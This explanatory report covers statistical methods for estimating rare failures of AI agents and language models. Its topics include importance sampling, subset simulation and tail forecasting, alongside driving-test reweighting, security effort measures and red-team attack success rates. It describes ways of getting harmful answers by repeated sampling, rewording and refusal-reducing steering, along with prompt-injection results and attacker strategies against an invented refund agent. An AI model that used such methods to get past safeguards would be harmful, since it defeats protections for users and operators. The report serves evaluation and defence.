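In an invented example, one in every 100,000 of a refund agent's tasks involves a customer who paid partly by gift card and partly by bank card and is returning one item. In 40% of these cases, the agent refunds the item's full price to each card. The 40% is a **conditional failure probability**, the chance of failure given that a stated condition holds. In a month of one million tasks, this weakness causes four wrongful refunds.

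A random review of 300,000 tasks would contain, on average, about three split-payment returns and 1.2 of these wrongful refunds. The chance of finding no wrongful refunds of this kind is about 0.30, the same as for the gift-refund mistake, which is equally common.

So the shop writes 500 split-payment returns of its own and gives them to the agent. If 200 go wrong, the failure rate on these returns is 40%, with a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6/500), or about 4 percentage points. If the shop also knew that exactly 1 task in 100,000 was a split-payment return, it could estimate the rate of these wrongful refunds at between 3.6 and 4.4 per million tasks. Random sampling would need about 83 million tasks for the same precision, almost seven years of the shop's business.

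But the shop also has to estimate the 1 in 100,000. If that estimate comes from three sightings in 300,000 records, the true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.9 in 100,000 (the 95% interval for a count of three). Multiplying by 40% gives 0.8 to 12 wrongful refunds per million tasks. Another 5,000 constructed tests would make the 40% more precise but would barely narrow this range.

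The shop would do better to look for more split-payment returns in its records. This takes relatively little work, because the search only has to recognise these returns, not check whether the agent handled them correctly. Searching all 1,000,000 records from a month would find about ten, and narrow the range to between 1.9 and 7.4 wrongful refunds per million. A year's records would contain about 120 and narrow it to between 3.3 and 4.8, provided that customers' habits stayed the same all year. Even finding none in 300,000 records would be useful, because the zero-failure bound would then limit the frequency of these returns to about 1 in 100,000, and so limit the wrongful refunds caused by this weakness to about 4 per million.

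The 500 constructed requests may also not resemble real ones. The 4-point margin allows for chance but not for staff who write more clearly than customers do. Zhao and colleagues propose checking whether the failure rates in simulated and real tests agree within a stated tolerance. In their illustration, 17 of 500 scenarios on the road end in a near-miss, compared with 45 of 2,000 in simulation. The simulator fails the check because the testers can't be 95% confident that the two rates are within two percentage points. They add that when failures are very rare, a small real sample will usually contain none, so the check proves little. The shop has only three real split-payment returns, so it has almost no way to confirm the 40%.

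The constructed tests also cover only this one weakness. The random sample is still the only evidence about weaknesses that nobody at the shop has thought of.

### Rates for an invented distribution

Researchers can choose P themselves instead of measuring it. Kim and colleagues took nine word problems based on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths questions, and varied the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each. Their P gives every version of a problem the same probability. They had a model attempt each version several times, took the most common answer, and counted a failure if that answer was wrong.

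The failures were heavily concentrated. On a problem about juggling, 82% of the failures by gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, involved the fraction 2/7. To find such patterns without trying every version, the researchers used the **cross-entropy method**, which learns a good Q from the failures it meets:

1. Draw versions from the current Q, which starts out uniform.
2. Keep the ones that the model gets wrong, and weight each by P/Q.
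3. Shift Q towards the names and numbers that are common among these weighted failures.
4. After ten rounds, mix some of P back in and estimate the failure rate with the importance-sampling formula.

This took up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling to reach the same precision. That figure comes from one model (Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite) on one problem, with a majority vote over 16 attempts. With four attempts, the saving on the same problem almost disappeared. The other combinations of model and problem took at most about 17 times fewer runs, and a few saved nothing. Voting helps because it removes random slips and leaves the model's consistent mistakes, which Q can learn. A refund agent that handles each request once would probably benefit less.

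The method also needs failures to update Q, so Q doesn't change after a round that produces none. Nine combinations of model and problem produced no failures in 100,000 versions, and the researchers left them out of the comparison. The lowest rate they estimated from observed failures was 17 in 100,000, which is higher than the "five nines" rate of one in 100,000.

**Subset simulation** can reach rarer events by working up to them through milder ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use it in a system called RareTrap. One behaviour they study is extreme length, an answer of at least 20,000 tokens (word fragments). If F₁, F₂ and so on are increasingly extreme events, each contained in the one before, then the probability of the last is

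p = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × P(F₃ given F₂) × …

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, the researchers began with 1,000 random prompts and found that the longest tenth of the answers had at least 878 tokens. They kept those 100 prompts and altered them at random, accepting only changes that kept the answer above 878 tokens, until they had 1,000 again. The longest tenth of the new answers exceeded 1,719 tokens. They repeated the process with that cutoff, and the longest tenth then exceeded 8,118. In a final set of 1,000 answers above 8,118 tokens, about a third reached 20,000. Multiplying these fractions gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. Each fraction is large enough to estimate from a modest sample, so the whole estimate took only 3,700 runs. The same number of random prompts would have produced about one 20,000-token answer on average.

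This works because length is a matter of degree. But an agent either pays a wrongful refund or refuses it, so the shop would need a graded measure of how close the agent came to paying.

RareTrap creates synthetic prompts by picking a random point in an abstract space and converting it into 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a "surrogate" language model. These prompts need not resemble anything a person would type. The measured failure rate can depend heavily on the surrogate. Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B gave extremely long answers to 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but to 0.9% of those built from Qwen3-0.6B's. Eshra and colleagues warn readers to treat their probabilities as controlled reference measures, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence". The probabilities are still useful for comparing models on identical prompts. With the Qwen surrogate, the rates for ten open models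 ranged from 0.13% to 100%.

### Rates for a single prompt

If the prompt is fixed and only the answer varies, P is the probability the model assigns to each possible answer. Anyone with access to the model's weights can calculate it exactly, so there is no need to invent it or measure it in traffic. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses these probabilities to estimate how likely a model is to answer a particular prompt harmfully.

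Their Q is an unsafe version of the same model, made by "activation steering", which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal signals so that it refuses less often. They sample answers from the unsafe version and weight each by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

They first show that testing a single answer per request can be misleading. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer to each of 313 harmful requests, always choosing the most likely next word, it complied with 1.6% of them. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it had complied at least once with 74%. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to give estimates similar to those from 10,000 ordinary samples, and it could estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. An ordinary sample of 500 would miss such an event 95% of the time.

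These very low estimates are harder to verify. The benchmark of 10,000 ordinary samples would contain only one such answer on average, and the main comparison leaves out prompts for which the benchmark contained none. One published estimate is 5 in a trillion, which is too low for any feasible amount of ordinary sampling to confirm.

The researchers also had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For the model Phi-4, one rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes from about 1 in a million to 19%. A precise figure for one prompt can therefore be badly wrong for a near-identical one, and it isn't a rate for any population of users. Angell and colleagues say that estimating rates over realistic prompts would be valuable future work. The 40% in the refund example could also depend heavily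 on how the shop's staff worded their 500 requests.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the prompt fixed, but does not require building an unsafe model. The method samples only from the original model and repeatedly shifts effort towards partial answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. This removes the risk of choosing a poor Q, but it still estimates the probability for only one prompt.

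### Extrapolating to more queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) test a small sample of queries and extrapolate to a much larger number from the same source, without reweighting.

For each query, the Anthropic-led team measures p, the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. Most queries have a tiny p, and much of the risk comes from the few with the highest. The team converts p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that for high scores

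ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The researchers fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the sample. To predict the worst of 90,000 queries, they set the share to 1/90,000 and solve for ψ.

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of its forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72% of the forecasts of the worst query were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been far larger. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. In tests on multiple-choice questions about behaviour such as power-seeking, the average error in the worst query's probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for simpler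 methods.

Most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword, because sampling whole answers would have taken too much computation. Angell and colleagues instead made their own estimates for whole answers. Using 30% of 7,725 reworded requests, they predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well. That is encouraging, but it is a much shorter extrapolation than from 900 to 90,000.

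Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and that people trying to misuse the model don't adapt to its answers. They also acknowledge that the sample may be too small to show what the extreme tail looks like. For example, a sample of 1,000 refund tasks has only a 1% chance of including one of the invented split-payment returns, so the ten highest scores would almost certainly come from other weaknesses. The line through those scores could predict the right number of failures only by luck.

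The four approaches answer different questions, and their figures are not interchangeable.

| Study | What varies | What stays fixed | Where the frequencies come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Names and numbers in a maths problem | The problem's template | Researchers make all versions equally likely |
| Angell and colleagues | The model's answer | The prompt | The model's own probabilities |
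| Eshra and colleagues | The prompt | The program that generates prompts | Researchers choose the program |
| Jones and colleagues | The queries and how many there are | The source of the queries | Researchers assume that testing matches use |

### Driving tests with measured traffic

Researchers who test self-driving cars have measured P. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) used recordings from instrumented cars in Michigan, including a database covering 34.9 million miles, to count how often human drivers made each of 33 manoeuvres, such as changing lane or braking at a certain rate, given the positions and speeds of the cars around them. Sampling from these frequencies produces simulated traffic that behaves much like the recorded traffic.

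Serious danger is as rare in this traffic as on a real motorway, so the researchers made it more common by changing how one vehicle at a time behaves. At each moment, the program takes every manoeuvre a nearby vehicle could make and multiplies its natural frequency by the estimated chance that it would lead to a crash with the car under test. It then adds up the results for each vehicle. If any vehicle could pose a danger, the program picks the one with the highest total and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more likely. The other vehicles behave naturally. The researchers weight each resulting crash by P/Q.

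One of the two simulated cars crashed in 4.6% of these tests, each 400 metres long. In natural traffic it crashed about once in 1.5 million miles, or fewer than 2 times in 10 million tests. After weighting, the two rates agreed within the margin of error the researchers had set, both overall and for each of five types of crash. Reaching that precision took 23,200 tests instead of 141 million, about 6,000 times fewer. For the other car, it took about 500 times fewer.

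The method is this efficient partly because it changes so little. Feng and colleagues altered fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres near the car. Importance sampling quickly loses efficiency as more variables are altered, because the weight for a whole drive is the product of the weights for all its altered steps. The same problem arises with AI agents. Angell and colleagues outline, but haven't tested, a version of their method for long conversations in which the weights multiply from one turn to the next. A shop that wanted to test whole refund conversations would probably do best to alter one or two messages and leave the rest natural.

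Both rates come from simulations, so their agreement shows that the reweighting works, but not that either simulation predicts crashes on real roads. The recordings were of motorway driving in daylight on dry surfaces, so the results provide no evidence about driving in rain or darkness. If no recorded driver made a particular manoeuvre, its natural frequency is zero and the program never uses it, however dangerous it might be.

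The simulated drivers make manoeuvres that real drivers made, only more often. None of them is trying to cause a crash, despite the word "adversarial" in the paper's title. The crashes are therefore sampled failures, and the recorded frequencies are the right weights, though they would be wrong for a driver who wanted to cause a crash.

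## Why does a low failure rate in ordinary use not protect against an attacker?

A reliability estimate weights each kind of input by how often it occurs in ordinary use, but an attacker can choose which inputs occur. In the formula p = q₁f₁ + q₂f₂ + …, he controls the q's. Ordinary customers trigger the invented gift-refund mistake only once in 250,000 tasks. For someone who makes only the kind of request that can trigger it, the failure rate is one in five, and five requests give him a two-in-three chance of at least one wrongful refund.

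The zero-failure bound limits the total of q × f but constrains any single f very little. With a bound of 1 in 100,000, the agent could still fail every time on a kind of request that makes up less than 1 in 100,000 tasks.

Suppose a fraudster starts out knowing nothing about the refund agent's weaknesses (all figures here are invented). He makes claims that no honest customer would make, and one in 500 succeeds. He learns something from each refusal about what the agent checks, so he stops making claims of that sort. After about 500 tries he finds a claim that works one time in five, and from then on he makes only that kind. Another 100 claims bring him about 20 refunds. Then he tells fifty people, who make ten claims each and collect about 100 more refunds.

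That adds 1,100 tasks, about 0.1% of the shop's monthly traffic, and results in about 120 wrongful refunds. The clean review of 300,000 tasks had put the limit at about 10 wrongful refunds a month. The review was sound and the agent is the same, but that limit no longer holds because the shop's mix of customers has changed.

### Effort instead of operating time

Engineers usually measure reliability against hours of operation or number of tasks. Neither works well for deliberate attacks, because a system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach, however weak it is. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) propose measuring security against the attacker's effort instead. Effort includes money, hours, skill and practice on a different system, which the target's owner never sees. It also includes bribery, where time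 hardly matters and the chance of success depends on the size of the bribe.

If E is the effort an attacker needs for the next breach, the counterpart of reliability is

R(e) = P(E > e)

which is the probability that the system withstands an attack of effort e. The shop might say, for example, that a fraudster who spends 40 hours has a 30% chance of a wrongful refund (invented figures). To turn this into monthly losses, it would also have to know how many hours fraudsters will spend each month. Littlewood and colleagues leave that question aside, partly because the information is hard to get. They also think it more natural to describe a system by its resistance to a given effort than by an average over whatever attackers happen to do.

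Their paper is openly tentative and consists largely of questions. One is whether R(e) must eventually fall to zero. Some systems might never be breached, whatever the effort, and they would then have no average effort to breach. Another is how attackers choose what to try. Attackers may invent attacks that neither they nor the owner had imagined at the start, and they abandon approaches that seem exhausted. The probabilities of different inputs therefore keep changing during an attack, and Littlewood and colleagues conclude that security never has the fixed operational profile that reliability estimates assume.

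Researchers soon tried to measure effort directly. *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) describes two experiments on measuring attackers' effort and reward. For *Security intrusion process* (1997), researchers invited undergraduates to attack a real distributed computer system and recorded what they did. The researchers hypothesised that an attack has a learning phase, a phase of standard attacks and a phase of innovative ones, and that attackers have little chance of success in the learning phase. If they are right, an hour of effort is more likely to succeed in some phases than in others, though undergraduates may not be typical attackers.

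### The chance of at least one success

The simplest model ignores these stages. It assumes that every try costs the same and succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others. By the same reasoning as for the zero-failure bound, all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The fraudster who succeeds once in 500 tries has an 86% chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries, because (499/500)¹⁰⁰⁰, the chance that every try fails, is about 0.14. His chance reaches 50% after 347 tries and 95% after about 1,500.

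By the zero-failure bound, a tester needs 3/p tasks without a failure to rule out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence. An attacker facing that rate has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in the same number of tries. If an agent refuses 99.8% of fraudulent claims, that number is 1,500, and an attacker who can automate his claims will get through them fairly quickly.

### When tries are not independent

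An average of 1 in 500 can come about in different ways. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1% of the shop's orders have a flaw in their records, and that the agent pays one in five false claims on these orders and none on other orders. The average success rate is still 1 in 500, because 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002.

A fraudster who makes 1,000 claims on one random order will almost certainly succeed if the order is flawed and will never succeed if it isn't, so his overall chance is about 1%. A group of fraudsters who use a different order for every claim have an 86% chance of at least one success.

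| How the attackers spend 1,000 tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| All on one random order | 1% |
| 10 on each of 100 random orders | 59% |
| 1 on each of 1,000 random orders | 86% |

Someone who knows which orders are flawed has an 89% chance of succeeding within ten tries. A tester who reports a success rate of 1 in 500 should therefore also report how the tries were spread over targets. The spread also affects which defences work. If the shop allowed only one claim per order, it would usually stop the persistent customer with one flawed order but do nothing against the group with 1,000 orders.

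Learning has the opposite effect, making the formula underestimate the attacker's chance of success. Littlewood and colleagues consider an attacker who guesses passwords from a finite list and never repeats a guess. With 1,000 possible passwords, her first guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. After 900 failures, her next guess has a 1 in 100 chance, and she is certain to succeed by the thousandth. The formula for independent tries would give her only a 63% chance of succeeding by then. She could also sell her list of failed guesses to another attacker, who would then need less effort.

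A sensible attacker also tries her best ideas first, which lowers the chance of success on later attempts. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that this decline and the gains from learning might roughly cancel out, which would make a constant p a reasonable approximation. They call for experiments to find out, and describe the assumption of independence as "too simplistic".

Some weaknesses, once breached, allow many more breaches with hardly any extra effort, so breaches arrive in clusters. For this reason, Littlewood and colleagues define E as the effort needed for the first breach through a particular weakness. The fraudster needed 500 tries to get the first refund, but only five tries for each of the next twenty.

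### How close the nearest error can be

Geometry helps to explain why a search for errors in an image classifier can succeed where random testing finds almost nothing. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) treats an image with n colour values as a point in n-dimensional space. Adding random noise with standard deviation σ to each value moves the point a distance of about σ√n.

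Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, like a wall. Only the part of the movement that points straight at the wall can carry the image across it. That part has a standard deviation of σ however many dimensions there are, and nearly all the rest of the movement runs parallel to the wall. If the wall is at distance d, the error rate under noise, μ, is the chance that a normally distributed quantity lands more than d/σ standard deviations out on one side:

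μ = Φ(−d/σ), so d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

In an example from the paper, small images have 3,072 colour values, σ is 0.1 and the error rate is 1%. The nearest error is then 0.23 away, while typical noise moves an image by 5.54, more than 20 times as far. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 colour values, the same formula puts the nearest error 4.75σ away if only one noisy copy in a million produces an error. Typical noise moves the image by 388σ. A tester would have to check about a million noisy copies to see one mistake, but an attacker who knows the right direction can cause one with a change about 1.2% the size of typical noise.

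Making the classifier more reliable helps little against an attacker. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million removes 9,999 of every 10,000 errors, but only about doubles the distance to the nearest error, from 2.33σ to 4.75σ.

Real classifiers don't have flat boundaries. To see how much this matters, Ford and colleagues found the level of random noise that caused errors 1% of the time on each test image, then searched for the nearest error. For most images, the distance was close to what they would expect from a flat boundary. One exception was a model for recognising handwritten digits, whose training had made it resistant to small deliberate changes but which performed worse under random noise than an ordinary model did.

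For images that already contain noise, a theorem shows that at least half lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, even if the boundary of the error region isn't flat. For a given error rate, a flat boundary keeps errors farthest from the typical noisy image.

None of these distances transfers directly to language models. Text consists of separate words, so nobody can shift a sentence by a tiny amount in any direction, and there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two refund requests. A language model converts words into lists of numbers, but someone who can only send text can produce only the lists that correspond to words. The geometric argument also depends on the right answer staying the same after the change, but adding "not" to a customer's message can reverse it. Customers' requests are also not random noise around one original request, so the shop can't use its failure rate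 as μ.

It still seems plausible that failures can be rare in a random sample of text but easy to find by searching. Angell and colleagues' rewording experiment is consistent with this. But there is no formula for how easy the search would be, so researchers have to measure it.

### Finding one failure and measuring the rate

In an early DeepMind study, *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) measured how much testing a guided search for failures could save. They used two kinds of simulated agent. One drove a car round randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body that started in a random standing pose, and it failed if the body fell over.

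In random testing, the researchers ran the agent from ordinary starting conditions until it failed. For the guided search, they trained a second program to predict failures, using records from the agent's training, when it was weaker and failed more often. The search drew a batch of ordinary starting conditions, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. The table gives the median results for five agents of each kind.

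| Task | Runs to find a failure, random | Runs to find a failure, guided | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

For the humanoid, random testing would have taken 77 hours on average to find a failure. The guided search took about six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. A tester would have needed more than 300,000 random runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a fall, which is more runs than the agent's entire training used.

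The search used only starting conditions from the ordinary distribution, so enough random testing would eventually have found the same failures. An attacker can go outside that distribution, but would rarely have the training records that made this search so quick.

Uesato and colleagues also used their predictor for importance sampling to estimate the overall failure rate. They needed 15,000 humanoid runs to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% probability. That is 34 times fewer runs than random testing needed, but about 450 times more than their search needed to find one failure. An attacker has a much easier job than an assessor with the same tools, because the attacker can stop at the first failure while the assessor's estimate has to cover every way the agent can fall.

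Agents that never failed in random testing also differed widely in reliability. When the researchers randomly tested 50 versions of the humanoid agent, 36 never fell, so the results gave no basis for choosing among those 36. The guided method picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would have selected on average.

This approach depends on the finished agent failing in roughly the same ways as its weaker predecessors. Uesato and colleagues used the predecessors' failures because the finished agent had too few to learn from. They argued that the cross-entropy method would struggle for the same reason, and it later did in some of Kim and colleagues' tests on language models.

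### Measuring the failure rate and the effort together

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, mostly at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested one system both in ordinary use and against attackers. A language model continued short story excerpts by one sentence. A second model, the filter, had to reject any sentence in which a character was injured, and it failed if it let one through.

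The researchers trained a baseline filter on ordinary story data, then trained three more versions, each with a further batch of examples designed to fool the filter. Contractors wrote the first batch by hand, a language model paraphrased those examples to make the second, and contractors used a software tool to produce the third. The researchers then tested all four filters on 100,033 ordinary snippets, of which 2,447 contained injuries. They also timed how long contractors took to find a new failure in the baseline and final versions.

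| Measure | Baseline filter | Final filter |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in the ordinary sample | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The ordinary sample showed no difference between the two filters, although the final one took about twice as much effort to defeat. The low miss rate did not make either filter hard to fool. The baseline let through about one injury per 50,000 snippets in the ordinary sample. At an assumed ten seconds per snippet, someone reading random snippets would need about 140 hours to come across one, while a contractor with the tool needed 13 minutes.

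These two kinds of failure aren't quite equivalent. The contractors tended to submit borderline cases, especially against the stronger filters, and the worst examples that got past the final version mostly implied an injury without describing one. But when Ziegler and colleagues used the tool themselves, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had. The 26 minutes is therefore specific to these contractors and this tool, and a more skilled attacker might need less time. With the filter unchanged, the tool cut the time by more than a third.

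The low miss rate required filters strict enough to reject about a quarter of harmless sentences. This hardly matters for a story generator, which can write another sentence, but a shop that rejected a quarter of its legitimate refund claims would soon get complaints.

*Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Redwood's follow-up, explains that the original aim was a system that never produced an injury, as far as the team could tell. The project fell short. Doubling the time an attacker needs to 26 minutes is a real improvement, but it is still not very long.

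### Fifty ordinary ride requests

An attack can consist entirely of ordinary requests. One evening in 2025, 50 people gathered on a dead-end street in San Francisco and all ordered driverless taxis from Waymo at the same time. Hong (2026), in *A San Francisco 'tech prankster' got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same street*, reports that the pile-up led the company to disable rides until the next morning. According to Bedigan (2025), the prank took place in July and the shutdown applied to the immediate area. The organiser, software engineer Riley Walz, described it as a "DDOS", after the distributed denial-of-service attacks in which many computers overwhelm a website with requests.

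Much of this account comes from Walz himself. SFist's *50 Waymos Sent to Dead End SF Street in Pranksters DDOS Attack* (2025) notes that he documented the prank on social media. Waymo did not respond to Hong's request for comment.

Each of the fifty people requested a car to where they were standing, as Waymo's customers normally do. A reviewer or filter checking the requests one at a time would have accepted them all. The failure was still adversarial because the coordination between the requests was hostile.

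Fifty ride requests in a row from the same dead-end street look impossible if we assume that customers act independently. If one request in 10,000 came from that street (an invented figure), the chance would be 1 in 10²⁰⁰. Customers sometimes act together, for example when a concert ends, so Waymo's records probably contain surges outside concert halls, but they are much less likely to contain one on a dead-end street.

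The refund agent could have a similar weakness. Suppose it sends doubtful claims to human staff, who can check 40 an hour, and pays automatically if nobody replies within an hour (an invented rule). If 400 people each submit one plausible but false claim at once, most of them will get their money, even though the agent might handle every one of those claims correctly on a quiet day. To estimate this risk, the shop would have to record how many doubtful claims arrive together, as well as the contents of each.

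## What does a red-team result say about reliability?

**Red teaming** is a deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail. AI developers do it before release, often with outside specialists, and many now publish a numerical result. The **attack success rate** is the share of attack attempts that succeed for a stated attacker, set of goals, number of tries and scoring rule.

An attack success rate can't be used as a failure probability. Suppose a red team sends the invented refund agent 1,000 false claims and gets 20 of them paid (these figures, like all those about the shop, are invented). The attack success rate is 2%, but that doesn't mean 2% of the shop's refunds are wrongful. A different team could have reported 0.1% or 40% for the same agent.

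### What the rate depends on besides the model

A red team's success rate depends partly on its goals. A team that tries for small refunds will probably succeed more often than one that tries for large ones. Some published goals are hardly harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reviewed 160 requests that an earlier study used as examples of what a model should refuse. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they thought that one clearly broke OpenAI's rules, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The earlier study reported success rates above 80% in that category for two OpenAI models and treated this as a serious weakness.

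The attacker's skill and access matter too, as the contractors' software tool in Redwood's experiment showed. An attacker who can practise on the target has an advantage over one who has to develop attacks on another model and hope they carry over.

Testers can also calculate success rates in different ways. One team might report the share of its claims that the agent paid. Another might make 50 attempts at each goal and report the share of goals it reached at least once, which can rise but not fall with more attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that published "attack success rates" usually count goals rather than attacks, and that many papers don't explain the calculation clearly.

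Finally, someone has to judge whether an attempt succeeded. The shop can check whether money went out on a claim it knows to be false. For harmful text, the judge is often another language model, which makes mistakes.

### Comparing two rates

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a medical trial estimates survival among patients generally. They consider a comparison of two rates meaningful if the underlying probabilities are comparable ("conceptual coherence") and each rate accurately measures its own probability ("measurement validity"). A trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail the first condition, however many patients it enrolled.

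Their main example comes from a 2023 study in which Huang and colleagues compared two methods for getting harmful answers from Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. The researchers reported a success rate of 0.89 for their new method and 0.31 for an established one. For the established method, they generated and judged one answer per request. For the new method, they generated 392 answers per request and judged only the one that a scoring program picked as most promising.

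The higher figure is therefore close to the share of requests that produce a harmful answer at least once in 392 tries. A request that the model refuses 99% of the time has a 98% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in that many tries. If every request were equally hard, a method that worked about once in 180 tries would reach 0.89. The new method may still be better, but we can't tell from these two numbers. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the established method 392 tries as well.

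They also tested repetition alone, putting the same 160 requests, unaltered, to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, their judge counted at least one answer as a success. The best of 17 specialised methods in the earlier study had scored 88% on that model, with a similar number of tries. The two judges weren't identical, so the five-point gap means little, but repetition could account for much of the specialised methods' apparent success.

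Errors in judging can break the second condition. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failed attempts that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the reported rate is

t × α + f × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems with the same true rate, 0.5, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The reported rates will still differ, at 0.46 and 0.60, if the judge's true positive rate t and false positive rate f are 0.76 and 0.16 for the first system and 0.90 and 0.30 for the second. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case in which a rule-based judge gave 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge built on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order.

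False positives inflate the measured success rate most when real successes are rare. If 1 in 500 false claims succeeds against the refund agent, and a judge recognises 90% of these successes but also counts 1% of the failures as successes, the reported rate is 1.2%, about six times the true rate of 0.2%.

### Success by number of attempts

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report it published with the model in July 2026, gives several attack success rates for prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or web page. The table shows results for Opus 5 with extended reasoning on and Anthropic's additional safeguards off. The last column, calculated from the published rates, shows how many scenarios would have had at least one successful attack if all attempts had been independent and equally likely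 to succeed.

| Test | Tries per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with a success | Expected if all attempts were alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 |
| Browser use | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 41 |

The successes were concentrated in a few scenarios. In the computer-use test, all of the successes (about 15) came from one of the 14 scenarios, where roughly 7.5% of attempts worked. The other 13 had no successes in 2,600 attempts, so the overall average of 0.54% doesn't match the observed rate in any scenario.

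Counting attempts rather than scenarios can change which setting looks safer. For the older Opus 4.8 in the computer-use test, 7.14% of attack attempts succeeded with extended reasoning and 6.21% without it. But attacks succeeded at least once in seven of the 14 scenarios with extended reasoning and in nine without it.

Another test in the system card reports the chance of success within a given number of attempts. For Opus 5 it was 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol it was 3.1% and 20.0%, though independent attempts at 3.1% would have reached 38% within 15. The gap is wider in an earlier benchmark. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100, when independent attempts would have reached 99% within 100. Assuming independent attempts can therefore greatly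 overstate the chance of success over repeated attempts, and a single-attempt rate understates it, so a developer has to measure the rate at each number of attempts that matters.

The 2.0% shows only that an attacker with 15 tries from this collection of attacks had about a 2% chance of succeeding against Opus 5 in these scenarios. The testers chose the collection's 1,130 attacks because they worked on several models. Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

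For the coding and computer-use tests, Anthropic used an attacker that improves with practice. It calls this threat model "deliberately permissive" because the attacker practised on the test scenarios and had many tries at each. Real attackers usually don't know the details of their target, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. But in the coding test the attacker had practised on earlier models, and an attacker that practised on Opus 5 might do better. The measured rates could therefore be higher or lower than those real attackers would achieve.

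With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios are a fair sample of their kind, the zero-failure bound is 3/129, so these attackers could still succeed within ten tries in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios. Dividing by all 1,290 attempts would give a bound ten times lower, but the table shows that the ten tries at one scenario aren't independent, as that calculation assumes. The title of The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* therefore goes too far, but the figures do support the title of Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

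Comparing laboratories is harder because they report different things. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gives a robustness score against known attacks, where higher is better. An outside tester can apply the same procedure to every laboratory's models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from the security company Gray Swan, whose attacks succeeded within 15 tries 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A gap that large would remain even with considerable judging error, but the 0.2-point gap between Gemini 4 Argon and its sibling Carbon (2.5%) might not.

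### How far a result should change someone's mind

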